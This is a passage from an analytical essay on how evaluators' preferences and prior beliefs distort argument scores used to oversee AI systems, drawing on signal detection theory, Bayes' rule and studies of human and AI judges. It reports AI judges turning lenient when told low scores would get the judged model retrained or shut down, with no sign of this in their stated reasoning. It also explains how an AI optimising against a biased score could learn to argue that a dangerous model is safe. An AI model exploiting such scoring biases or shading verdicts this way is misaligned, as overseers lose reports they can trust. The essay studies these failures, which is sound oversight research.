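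That is encouraging for known biases with plenty of data. But the CaLLM paper warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the data used to fit it. The method also needs the preferred answer for every comparison in that data. If the people who supplied those answers shared the judge's bias, the correction would preserve it. For the release decision, the overseers would need to know how earlier models behaved after release, not just whether the company's reviewers agreed with the score.

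No such outcomes exist for the questions where oversight matters most. For example, nobody has a record of which superhuman systems hid information from their operators. Barstad distinguishes outputs that people can test safely from those they cannot, and overseers could fit a correction on the first kind and apply it to the second. This would work only if the bias were the same on both. Suppose the company cares only a little about routine software questions, so w is 0.2 and the bias is 0.06. A correction fitted to those questions would lower the "safe" score in the release example from 0.80 to 0.74, which is still above 0.70.

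The size of an honest miscalibration might also change from one kind of system to another. A function that scores arguments about software 0.1 too high could score arguments about an unfamiliar kind of system 0.2 too high. But as long as better arguments still score higher there, the overseers can at least trust the ranking.

### A shifted threshold or a weaker ability

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers another way to separate the faults. In this theory, an evaluator forms a noisy impression of each claim and accepts the claim if the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the impressions separate true claims from false ones. The criterion, c, measures how strong an impression has to be, and a lower c means that the evaluator accepts claims more readily. If H is the share of true claims accepted and F the share of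 false claims accepted, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

A fair evaluator who accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. A less able evaluator might accept 67% and 33%, which lowers d′ to 0.88 and leaves c at 0.

A preference works like a change in the threshold, because adding 0.3 to a score has the same effect as accepting scores that are 0.3 lower. Suppose the fair evaluator starts to favour "safe", lowering the criterion by 0.5 for "safe" and raising it by 0.5 for "not safe":

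| Conclusion | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 91% | 37% | 1.68 | −0.5 |
| "Not safe" | 63% | 9% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 77% | 23% | 1.49 | 0 |

The evaluator still tells true from false as well as before on each side. But in the combined record, the two shifts cancel and d′ falls, so the evaluator looks impartial and slightly less able. Overseers who saw only the bottom row might prescribe practice in judging arguments, which would not correct the preference.

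Experiments with people suggest that the two faults are separate. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants judged whether news headlines were true. Time pressure made them worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to answer "true". They were more inclined to answer "true" when a headline fitted their ideology, with no credible change in ability. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* did find that people were slightly better at judging statements they agreed with, but the effect was about 0.08, compared with 0.66 for their general readiness to believe them.

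A judge can have a lower threshold without preferring a particular conclusion. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges a picture, a question and a proposed answer. When they added a plausible explanation, the judges' threshold for accepting an answer (c) fell by about 0.4 on average, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) showed no clear change. The judges became more lenient towards whichever answer the explanation supported, right or wrong.

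With plain explanations, the judges rejected about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers, a drop of 12.7 percentage points. Average accuracy barely showed this, falling by less than two points, because the judges also rejected about 9 fewer of the 84 correct answers.

To detect conclusion bias, overseers therefore have to compare the thresholds for different conclusions. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison in people. It distinguishes people who accept claims too easily in general from those with "myside bias", who have a lower threshold for claims that match their own views.

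### Changing only the preference

Finding that a scoring function applies different thresholds to two conclusions doesn't explain why the thresholds differ. Research on animal perception has a similar problem. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* points out that an animal's choices may shift because of how it perceives a stimulus or how it decides, and that a standard two-choice task cannot separate the two. A scoring function might likewise treat "safe" more leniently because of an honest mistake about the evidence.

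We can distinguish preference from honest error by asking whether the score would change if the evaluator wanted something different but the argument, the evidence and everything the evaluator knows stayed the same. The evaluator's prior belief, meaning how probable they thought the conclusion before seeing the argument, must also stay the same. The score would not change under the honest formula, because w does not appear in it, but would change by b times the change in w under the biased formula.

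This test compares the scores that the same argument receives under different preferences, so nobody needs to know whether the claim is true or how good the argument is. That makes it useful on questions without checked outcomes. Changing only the preference is difficult. An experimenter can pay some reviewers for one conclusion and others for the opposite one, or tell an AI judge that its user hopes for a certain answer. But an AI judge may have acquired a preference in training that no instruction removes, so an unchanged score does not prove that the judge is impartial.

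Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Context Over Content*. Three AI judges rated the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and the experimenters changed only one sentence in the judges' instructions. In some versions, the sentence said that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the responses. In another, it said that high scores would lead to that model's deployment to millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, the share of a set of subtly harmful responses that a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the deployment sentence was added.

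Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment sentence to make judges stricter. Threats and rewards both made judges more lenient, so they may have been reacting to any mention of high stakes rather than protecting the model they were judging. The experiment shows that something other than the responses affected the verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about the judges' preferences.

### Three hard cases

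An honest error can favour one side. Suppose a reviewer trusts safety tests too much because they don't know that models sometimes behave better when being tested. Most arguments for "safe" rely on passed tests, so the reviewer scores them too high. A reviewer who wanted a delay but had the same gap in knowledge would make the same mistake, so the error doesn't come from a preference. Telling the reviewer how models can behave under testing should correct it.

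The test is harder to apply when people have already written their judgement into a rule. The engineers who counted past failures at half weight built a function that gives the same score whatever anyone wants today, so rerunning it can't reveal whether a preference shaped its design. The overseers have to ask whether the engineers would have chosen half weight if they had wanted a delay. If they would have, the rule is an honest choice, though possibly a bad one; otherwise, their preference influenced the design.

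A reviewer who favors the release can sincerely believe they are neutral and still look harder for flaws in arguments against it. Their sincerity doesn't change the score, so it doesn't affect the test. Overseers also can't rely on an evaluator's stated reasons. Gupta and colleagues searched the written reasoning behind 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's judgements for references to the consequences in its instructions and found none. A keyword search could miss some references, but reading the reasoning would not have reliably revealed the effect.

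A rule can also be deliberately stricter where mistakes are more serious. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* describes a person in a dark room who presses a button whenever a faint light appears. When the experimenter starts charging them for each missed light, they press more often, which produces more correct reports and more false alarms. Their sensitivity has not changed, but they have lowered their threshold for pressing, which is reasonable now that misses cost them money.

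Let p be the probability that the model is safe, C the loss from releasing an unsafe model, and D the loss from holding back a safe one. The expected loss from releasing is (1 − p) × C, and the expected loss from waiting is p × D. Releasing has the lower expected loss when p is above C/(C + D). If a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a needless delay, the company should release only when p is above 0.95.

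The costs therefore belong in the threshold, not the score. A regulator and the company can then disagree about C and D while using the same estimate of p. If the function subtracted 0.2 from every "safe" score, even as a precaution, the score would depend on the conclusion, and anyone who then applied the 0.95 threshold would count the costs twice. The company might still exaggerate the cost of delay because it wants the release, but it would have to state that cost as a number that others could dispute.

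### Data, feedback and optimisation

More data helps with the two faults to different degrees. If 100 reviewers make independent random errors with a typical size of 0.2, their average will typically be off by only 0.02. But if they all add 0.3 for "safe", the average rises by 0.3 too, and their agreement makes the score look more trustworthy than it is. More checked outcomes help overseers estimate f, but a single correction in the earlier example would still converge to 0.65 and 0.55 however many cases they collected.

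An honest evaluator who learns that only 70% of the claims they scored at 0.9 were true can adjust their scores. An evaluator who prefers a particular conclusion may understand the same feedback but have no reason to act on it. Hubeny and colleagues expect that training people to tell true from false would probably not help those whose problem is myside bias. General knowledge may not help much either. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) found in German samples that ideological bias in judging factual claims was distinct from education and political knowledge. A proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, would give a biased evaluator a reason to be accurate, but only where someone can check the outcome.

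An AI judge's internal activity may offer a way around an unreliable verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 openly available AI evaluators and trained a probe, a simple model that reads a judge's internal activity, to predict which answer people preferred. After they removed the influence of surface features such as length and position, the probe still scored 0.686, compared with 0.507 when they shuffled the training labels. Some judges therefore contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. But the probe learns from human labels, so, like a separate correction, it is limited on questions where people cannot supply the right answer.

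An AI that optimises against the score makes the difference larger. Suppose a model is dangerous, and the best available argument for "not safe" has a quality of 0.80 and the best for "safe" has 0.55. The honest formula gives "not safe" the higher score even if the function is overconfident, so the AI does best by arguing for the truth. With b at 0.3, the biased formula gives "safe" 0.85 and "not safe" 0.80, so the AI does best by arguing that the dangerous model is safe.

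The bias can affect training even when it is too small to change a verdict. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests of position, tone, citations and claimed majorities, the typical model's verdict stayed the same but its probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of prompts. Overseers who checked only the verdicts would miss these shifts, but an AI trained to maximise the probability would be rewarded for exploiting them.

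An AI can exploit honest errors too, because they rarely depend on an argument's quality alone. If a scoring function overrates long arguments, an AI will learn to write longer ones. But length can help either conclusion, so an AI could pad arguments for both "safe" and "not safe" until both score high. Barstad's contradiction test would then expose this error, although it can miss a preference for "safe".

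## Prior belief and preference

A sensible objection to keeping the conclusion out of the score is that careful people distrust arguments for very improbable claims. Someone who reads a ten-line proof that 1 = 2 knows that some line is wrong before they find it, so they look for the one that divides by zero. A scoring function that ignored conclusions would not use that knowledge.

### Improbable conclusions and hidden errors

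Bayes' rule supports the objection. Suppose a reviewer checks a step that leads from true assumptions to some claim. The reviewer accepts every sound step, but also accepts one flawed step in ten because the error is well hidden. Suppose also that half of the steps people submit are sound when the claim is true. When the claim is false, all of them are flawed, since sound reasoning from true assumptions can't lead to a false conclusion. The reviewer therefore accepts a step 55% of the time when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, a likelihood ratio of 5.5.

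| Probability of the claim beforehand | Probability that a passed step is sound | Probability of the claim after the step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The steps look equally convincing in all three rows, but when the claim's prior probability is 0.01, about 19 in 20 of the steps that pass are flawed. To judge well how likely a step is to be sound, a reviewer has to consider the conclusion it leads to.

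In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted what looked like a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid of points. No fast algorithm, quantum or otherwise, had come close to the accuracy he claimed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it an extremely big deal if correct. Chen withdrew the claim within two weeks because of a bug, as Aaronson noted in an update to *That IACR preprint* (2024).

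A correct proof can also seem suspicious. In 2025 Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, proved that a computation of t steps needs memory that grows roughly with the square root of t, where his field had expected almost t. Spektrum's *Bahnbrechender Beweis entkräftet bisherige Annahmen über Speicherplatz* quotes him as saying that he thought at first something had to be wrong, because the result was so unexpected. The improbability of both results was a good reason to check them carefully, but it could not show which of them contained the error.

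### How scientists rate studies

Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) tested whether scientists judge research partly by its result. He ran a laboratory experiment with 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences, and an experimental survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of the controversy over extrasensory perception. In both studies, participants rated a research report more highly when it agreed with what they already believed. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. It was also larger for broad judgments, such as a study's overall quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

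Koehler argues that this pattern may be defensible on Bayesian grounds. Suppose, for example, that half of all studies are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are no better than a coin toss. A scientist who is 90% sure of a theory should expect a good study to support it 82% of the time. That scientist should put the chance that a study is good at 62% if its result supports the theory and 26% if it doesn't. For a scientist who is only 70% sure, the figures are 57% and 40%. So scientists should rate a study higher when it agrees with their beliefs, and more so when those beliefs are stronger, even if they have no preference about which theory is true. But Koehler also gives arguments against having scientists judge evidence this way.

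The scientists he surveyed probably did care about the outcome, since people on one side of a public dispute usually both believe their side and want it to win. *The Theory-Ladenness of Data* comes closer to isolating the effect of belief. The experimenters gave one group of people evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and another group evidence that they were warm-blooded. Each group came to believe what it had read, and then found data that fitted its theory more believable than data that didn't. Few people have a stake in the body temperature of dinosaurs, so when someone favors data that agree with a theory, that is poor evidence that they want the theory to be true.

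Bayesian reasoning does not justify every such effect. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's findings before reading the report. People rated the study's methods more highly when it confirmed their prediction, which the calculation above could justify. They also rated its findings as more important and more interesting, which is harder to justify because people generally learn less from a result they expected.

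In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how plausible its conclusion seems instead of by the support it offers (Nikolopoulou, 2023, *What Is Belief Bias?*). The mistake is clearest when the only question is whether a conclusion follows. One example is the argument that every safe model passes a certain test, this model passes it, and so this model is safe. Someone who already thinks the model is safe may accept this, although unsafe models might pass the test too. The Bayesian defence doesn't help here. A prior can help a reviewer estimate whether a long proof contains an unnoticed error, but this argument is short and its gap is easy to see.

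### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

People may also reach different verdicts on arguments because they put more work into judging some than others. In a study by Edwards and Smith (1996) of arguments on disputed subjects such as the death penalty, participants spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, came up with more objections to them and rated them as weaker. The bias also varied with the emotional conviction behind the belief.

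Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), argues that scrutinising unwelcome evidence more closely can be more reasonable than it looks. How strongly a study supports a theory depends partly on which other explanations of its results a person knows about. Someone who examines an unwelcome study closely may find a real alternative explanation, and they would be wrong to ignore it merely because they had been looking for one. Spending more time on results that don't fit is not obviously unreasonable either, since scientists do this with anomalies. So two people could start from the same pair of studies, scrutinise opposite ones, and reasonably end up disagreeing more than before.

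Kelly's defence weakens once people know they have examined one side more closely. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on an argument for "not safe" and finds three flaws, then spends ten minutes on an argument for "safe" and finds one. All four flaws may be real, but the reviewer should expect another fifty minutes on the second argument to turn up more, so the count of three to one is weak evidence of which argument is better. A scoring function can record how much scrutiny each argument received and correct for the difference, or give both the same amount. An overseer may still order extra checks of an improbable claim, as long as the score doesn't treat an argument nobody examined closely as one that survived close examination.

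### Counting the prior twice

The case against including the prior in the score is that an overseer may then count it twice. Let O be the overseer's odds on a claim before seeing the argument, and L the argument's likelihood ratio. The correct odds afterwards are L × O. If the scoring function already includes the same prior, the score is L × O, and an overseer who mistakes it for the strength of the argument multiplies by O again and gets L × O².

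For the claim that started at 0.01, O is 1/99 and L is 5.5, so the overseer should move from 1% to about 5%. If they count the prior twice, they fall to 0.06%, which means an argument for the claim has made them much less confident in it.

L × O² is larger than O only when L × O is larger than 1, so an argument can raise the overseer's confidence only if, under correct updating, it would be enough on its own to make the claim more likely than not. Weaker arguments lower confidence, however many there are. Three independent arguments with a ratio of 5.5 should take a claim from 0.01 to 0.63, and five should take it to 0.98, but with double counting each new argument lowers the overseer's confidence further. If the overseer already believes a claim, even a worthless argument can raise confidence in it. At a prior of 0.9, an argument with a ratio of 1 raises confidence to 0.99.

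When an AI knows more than its overseers, the arguments they most need are the ones showing that they are wrong. A scoring function that rewards arguments for their preferred conclusion would mark those arguments down.

### Scoring support separately

The usual remedy is to score how much an argument supports a claim, and to leave the credence (how probable the claim is, all things considered) to whoever uses the score. In the first table, the function would report 5.5 in every row. Each overseer would then combine that score with their own prior, so the prior would be counted in full, but only once. Overseers who start at 0.5 and 0.01 would still end up at 0.85 and 0.05, but they could use the same score and see exactly where they disagree.

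This also answers the objection about hidden errors. The probability that a step is sound depends on the conclusion, but the rates at which reviewers pass sound steps and miss flawed ones need not depend on it. Overseers can estimate those rates on steps whose correctness they already know. The estimate should take account of who is arguing, because some sources produce convincing but flawed arguments far more often than others. Readers commenting on a 2018 blog post about whether P equals NP, a major open question in computer science, linked to what they said were their own solutions. A referee may reasonably expect such proofs to fail, but that distrust should depend on the kind of source, so it should be just as strong when the same people try to prove something the referee believes.

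That post also gives examples of expert priors. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and most experts think they cannot. Williams put the chance that P equals NP at 20%. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, replied in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) that this was too high by nearly 20 percentage points, which would put the chance near zero.

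In 2025 the journal Frontiers of Computer Science published a claimed proof that P is not equal to NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that it fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for a certain logic problem. Williams rejected this argument even though he considered its conclusion 80% likely. His prior beliefs didn't entirely favor the paper, however, because it also claimed that solving the logic problem takes nearly as long as trying every answer, which is close to a hypothesis he doubted. Computational Complexity (2025) links to a reply from the paper's authors. Anyone can examine the disputed assumption without first taking a view on P and NP, but a referee who scored the paper by its headline conclusion would have had little reason to look for it.

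### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the logic problem 3-SAT, a formula has n true-or-false variables grouped into clauses of at most three, and the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Around 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that better algorithms could shrink the exponent only to some fixed fraction of n. Hundreds of later papers relied on it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, so its exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

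Most of the field had expected ETH to hold, but Williams was an exception. In his slides, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he gave a stronger version of the hypothesis about a 1% chance of being true and presented this as a minority opinion.

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and the company checked it the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The table follows hypothetical referees with three different priors who saw the proof before that check. The likelihood ratios are invented. Each row replaces the one above it.

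| What the referee knows | Likelihood ratio | Prior 0.50 | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof looks sound on reading | 5.5 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Lean accepts the proof | 500 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Experts also confirm that the Lean statement is the right one | 50,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.998 |

Before the check, the prior should have mattered a great deal. A referee who gave ETH a 5% chance of being false should have stayed doubtful after a good first reading and asked for a stricter test. The source's record was also relevant, because a year earlier an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had only found solutions already in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

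By October 2026 that record was badly out of date. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results, many on famous problems. Only some came with Lean proofs, and Aaronson mentions a partial result on the Hodge conjecture that failed because of a sign error. AI evaluators can have outdated priors too. Anthropic (2026) describes how Claude at first doubted its own correct result about the Riemann zeta function, possibly because it had learned from its training data that open problems are hard and AI models are limited.

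After the check, the prior should have had almost no effect on the referee's view of the individual steps. Lean applies the same rules to every theorem, whatever its conclusion, and a hidden error of the kind that invalidated Chen's algorithm would have stopped the proof from compiling. Chip.pl's *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?* (2026) identifies the part still to confirm as whether the formal statement matched the problem researchers had in mind. A referee who found the result hard to believe should therefore have turned first to the definitions of 3-SAT and of running time, which are far shorter than the proof and can be read without an opinion about ETH.

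The exact wording mattered because the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper, though one that still refutes ETH, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains. A referee could accept the refutation because of the Lean check and still want to read the argument for the sharper bound. Anthropic's separate refutation and the simpler proofs that other researchers posted within days made it even less likely that the formal statement contained a mistake. By 1 November, a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog (2026) took the proofs as correct and discussed their consequences.

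Experts can accept a checked proof well before they understand it. Henry Yuen had left open a problem in quantum complexity that an OpenAI model later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that he presumes the proof is correct because a Lean version reportedly exists, but that he will need time to digest it. A referee asked for one overall rating would have had to combine confidence in the proof's correctness with how well they understood it.

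A strong prior can also do harm before there is any argument to score, because few people look for a counterexample they don't expect to exist. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that after an OpenAI model disproved another conjecture, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said people's belief that it was true had probably limited their progress on it.

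### When a wish passes for a prior

Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that the refutation might make about 50 of his papers irrelevant or in need of another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Nothing suggests that this affected his judgement of the proof. But a referee with as much to lose could say that ETH is almost certainly true and that only extraordinary evidence could overturn it, and an impartial sceptic would say the same. The referee may not know whether they are being impartial. The test of changing only the preference would require taking 50 papers off the referee's record to see whether their opinion changes, which nobody can do.

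We can detect some of these cases with arithmetic. Suppose the referee still gives the refutation only a 10% chance after the Lean check. If they accept the likelihood ratio of 500, their prior must have been about 1 in 4,500. The week before, they should then have been willing to offer odds of 4,500 to 1 that ETH was true. If they would have offered only 20 to 1, something other than their prior is keeping the number down. They might answer that the check deserves a lower ratio, but then they should use the same lower ratio when Lean confirms a theorem they like.

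It also helps if people write down their priors before the argument appears. Williams can't have invented his doubts to suit OpenAI's proof, because they were already in his slides. In a passage quoted on Computer Science Stack Exchange (2019), he warned that such estimates are not rigorous and that the comparisons between problems matter more than the numbers. Still, even a rough estimate is hard to revise quietly once it is public. An early date doesn't prove that a belief was impartial, though, since the person may have wanted the same conclusion for twenty years.

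The reasons behind a prior are more revealing. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues that researchers should form beliefs about open conjectures from evidence short of proof, because refusing would discard much of what they know. Fortnow offered evidence of this kind for P ≠ NP, such as the absence of any non-trivial algorithm for some general problems. A commenter on his post argued instead that if P equals NP, large parts of complexity theory and essentially all of cryptography "fly out the window". This mixes evidence with preference. If P ≠ NP explains why so many problems have resisted attack, that is some evidence for it. The disaster for cryptographers if P equals NP is a reason to hope that P ≠ NP, but it isn't evidence.

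Belief and preference are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. In The Standard's interview *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said he felt vindicated, Paturi was surprised, and Impagliazzo said he would much rather a human had made the discovery. Impagliazzo still discussed what the result might lead to, and joined the other two in organising an independent review of the proofs. He didn't treat his disappointment as a reason to claim that the proof was probably wrong.

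Overseers can try to separate prior belief from preference in the same way when a company decides whether to release a model. Suppose the company says that its 95% confidence that the model is safe is simply its prior, based on long experience with its own models. The overseers can ask what it wrote down before the model was finished, and what probability it would give a competitor's model with a similar design and the same test results. If it gives the competitor's model 70%, it may know something about its own training that accounts for the other 25 points. If it can't say what that is, the overseers should start from 70%.

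## Evidence from human and AI evaluators

Experimenters can test for conclusion bias by giving evaluators the same piece of work with different conclusions. If the ratings differ, the conclusion affected them, but this may be because of what the evaluators already believed. To show that a preference was responsible, the experimenters would have to change what the evaluators wanted without changing their beliefs. Several experiments on people show that conclusions affect ratings, but they rarely separate preference from belief. Much of the work on AI judges instead tests whether a hint about the expected verdict changes the judge's verdict.

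### Same methods, different results

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so neither result had the better method overall. After reading a description and criticisms of each study, the students rated its quality from −8 to 8.

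Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online. The table shows the average ratings from both versions.

| Raters | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters, original | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 24 opponents, original | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 50 supporters, replication | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 68 opponents, replication | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Both times, each side thought that the study supporting its view was the better one, by between 1.8 and 3.2 points.

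Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart, but that claim has held up less well. It relied on the students' own reports of how their opinions had changed, and every student saw both studies, so there was no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. So people can rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still learn from it, but a scoring function built from their ratings would still score that evidence harshly.

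We can't tell from the ratings whether the students were defending a conclusion they wanted to be true or relying on what they already believed. The experimenters chose students with strong beliefs, and by Koehler's argument, even an impartial reader should be more suspicious of a study with a surprising result.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran a similar test on expert reviewers. He sent a short paper to 75 people who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology, and 67 replied. The paper described an invented experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity after adults stop rewarding them for it. Critics of behaviourism said they do, and behaviourists mostly denied it. Every reviewer saw the same introduction and methods. Some saw a graph in which the rewarded children stayed interested, and others saw the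 same graph with two of the curves' labels swapped, so that it showed the opposite.

Reviewers rated the methods on a scale where 2 meant marginal and 4 meant adequate. The average rating was 4.2 when the result was welcome, 2.4 when it was unwelcome and 3.4 when the paper left the results out. The size of this effect is very uncertain, because each group had only 12 to 14 reviewers. Mahoney's confidence interval for the gap between welcome and unwelcome results runs from 0.34 to 3.78 points. The reviewers also hardly agreed with one another about the methods. They had predicted an agreement of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect, but it was 0.03.

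A typing error provided a second test. The paper described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw the welcome result pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw the unwelcome result and 5 of the 14 who saw no results. The unwelcome result seems to have made reviewers read the methods more carefully, as well as rate them lower.

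Two further groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion that interpreted them either for or against behaviourism. The interpretation made no detectable difference, with methods ratings of 2.5 and 2.7. Reviewers apparently reacted to what the data implied and paid little attention to the author's interpretation, though the groups were small enough that a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. If the same holds for arguments, deleting an argument's last line would not stop reviewers from reacting to a conclusion they can infer.

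A larger experiment looked at reviewers who had no obvious theory to defend. The European Association of Science Editors' summary *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, gave the methods higher scores and found fewer errors. This suggests a general preference for positive findings, though reviewers might also have suspected that a careless trial had missed a real effect. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports that a later experiment found the same preference, though not a huge one.

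People may judge an argument by its conclusion even when told not to. Edwards and Smith gave 54 students arguments with a single premise, such as that the death penalty should stay because executing a murderer prevents further crimes. They stressed that students should judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they thought the conclusion was true. On five of seven issues, students still rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it. Across all students, the arguments for the two sides were rated about equally strong, at 3.53 and 3.57 out of 7, so the difference came from who was rating them.

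These single steps resemble the nodes in Barstad's argument networks, so the result is discouraging for his plan to have people judge one step at a time. But the students' arguments left out assumptions that Barstad would require. Whether preventing further crimes justifies execution depends on how much weight a person gives that benefit, and someone who gives it less can honestly find the step weak. Listing that judgement as a separate assumption might remove some of the disagreement. Edwards and Smith leave open whether their students were motivated to undermine unwelcome arguments, since their model requires only that people search their memory when an argument conflicts with a belief.

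### Numeracy and politics

If conclusion bias were mainly a lack of skill, overseers could reduce it by choosing more able evaluators. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, found the opposite. They gave people a table of results in which the obvious reading is wrong. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example:

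| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Someone who compares 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control increases crime. The shares in the last column, which people have to calculate for themselves, support the opposite conclusion.

When the numbers described a skin treatment, a politically neutral topic, people who were good with numbers did best, as Kahan and colleagues expected. When the same numbers described gun control, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively to reach the answer that suits their side.

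Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce the finding that numeracy increases political bias. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested a large representative sample of Americans on five disputed issues and found that more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited their politics. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in any version. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists four more papers that did not find the effect and describes the science as hardly settled. These results give little reason to fear that better evaluators will be more biased, though skill alone may not remove a bias.

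Even the original pattern may not come from a preference. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that the standard designs often cannot support the causal conclusions researchers draw from them. Researchers can randomly assign which result people see, but not people's politics, and people with different politics also hold different beliefs about the facts.

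Belief alone could produce Kahan's finding. Suppose everyone starts with the wrong comparison, 223 with 107, which suggests that gun control increases crime, and rechecks only if that answer surprises them. People who expected gun control to reduce crime will recheck, and the numerate ones will find the right answer. People who expected it to increase crime will stop at the wrong one. The two groups will then disagree most among people who can do the division, even though nobody cares which answer is right.

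Stagnaro and colleagues come closer to separating preference from belief. Their participants were more accurate when the result suited their politics, even after the analysis controlled for prior beliefs. This is probably the best evidence in this group of studies that wanting a conclusion matters as well as believing it. But surveys measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining effect could still come from belief. Giving randomly chosen people a financial reason to hope for one result would provide cleaner evidence, because their prior beliefs would be the same, on average, as everyone else's.

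### The Nimrod safety case

In institutions, a strong belief can also determine how much scrutiny an argument gets. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts from the official inquiry in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000.

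Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes passages in which he says this assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss.

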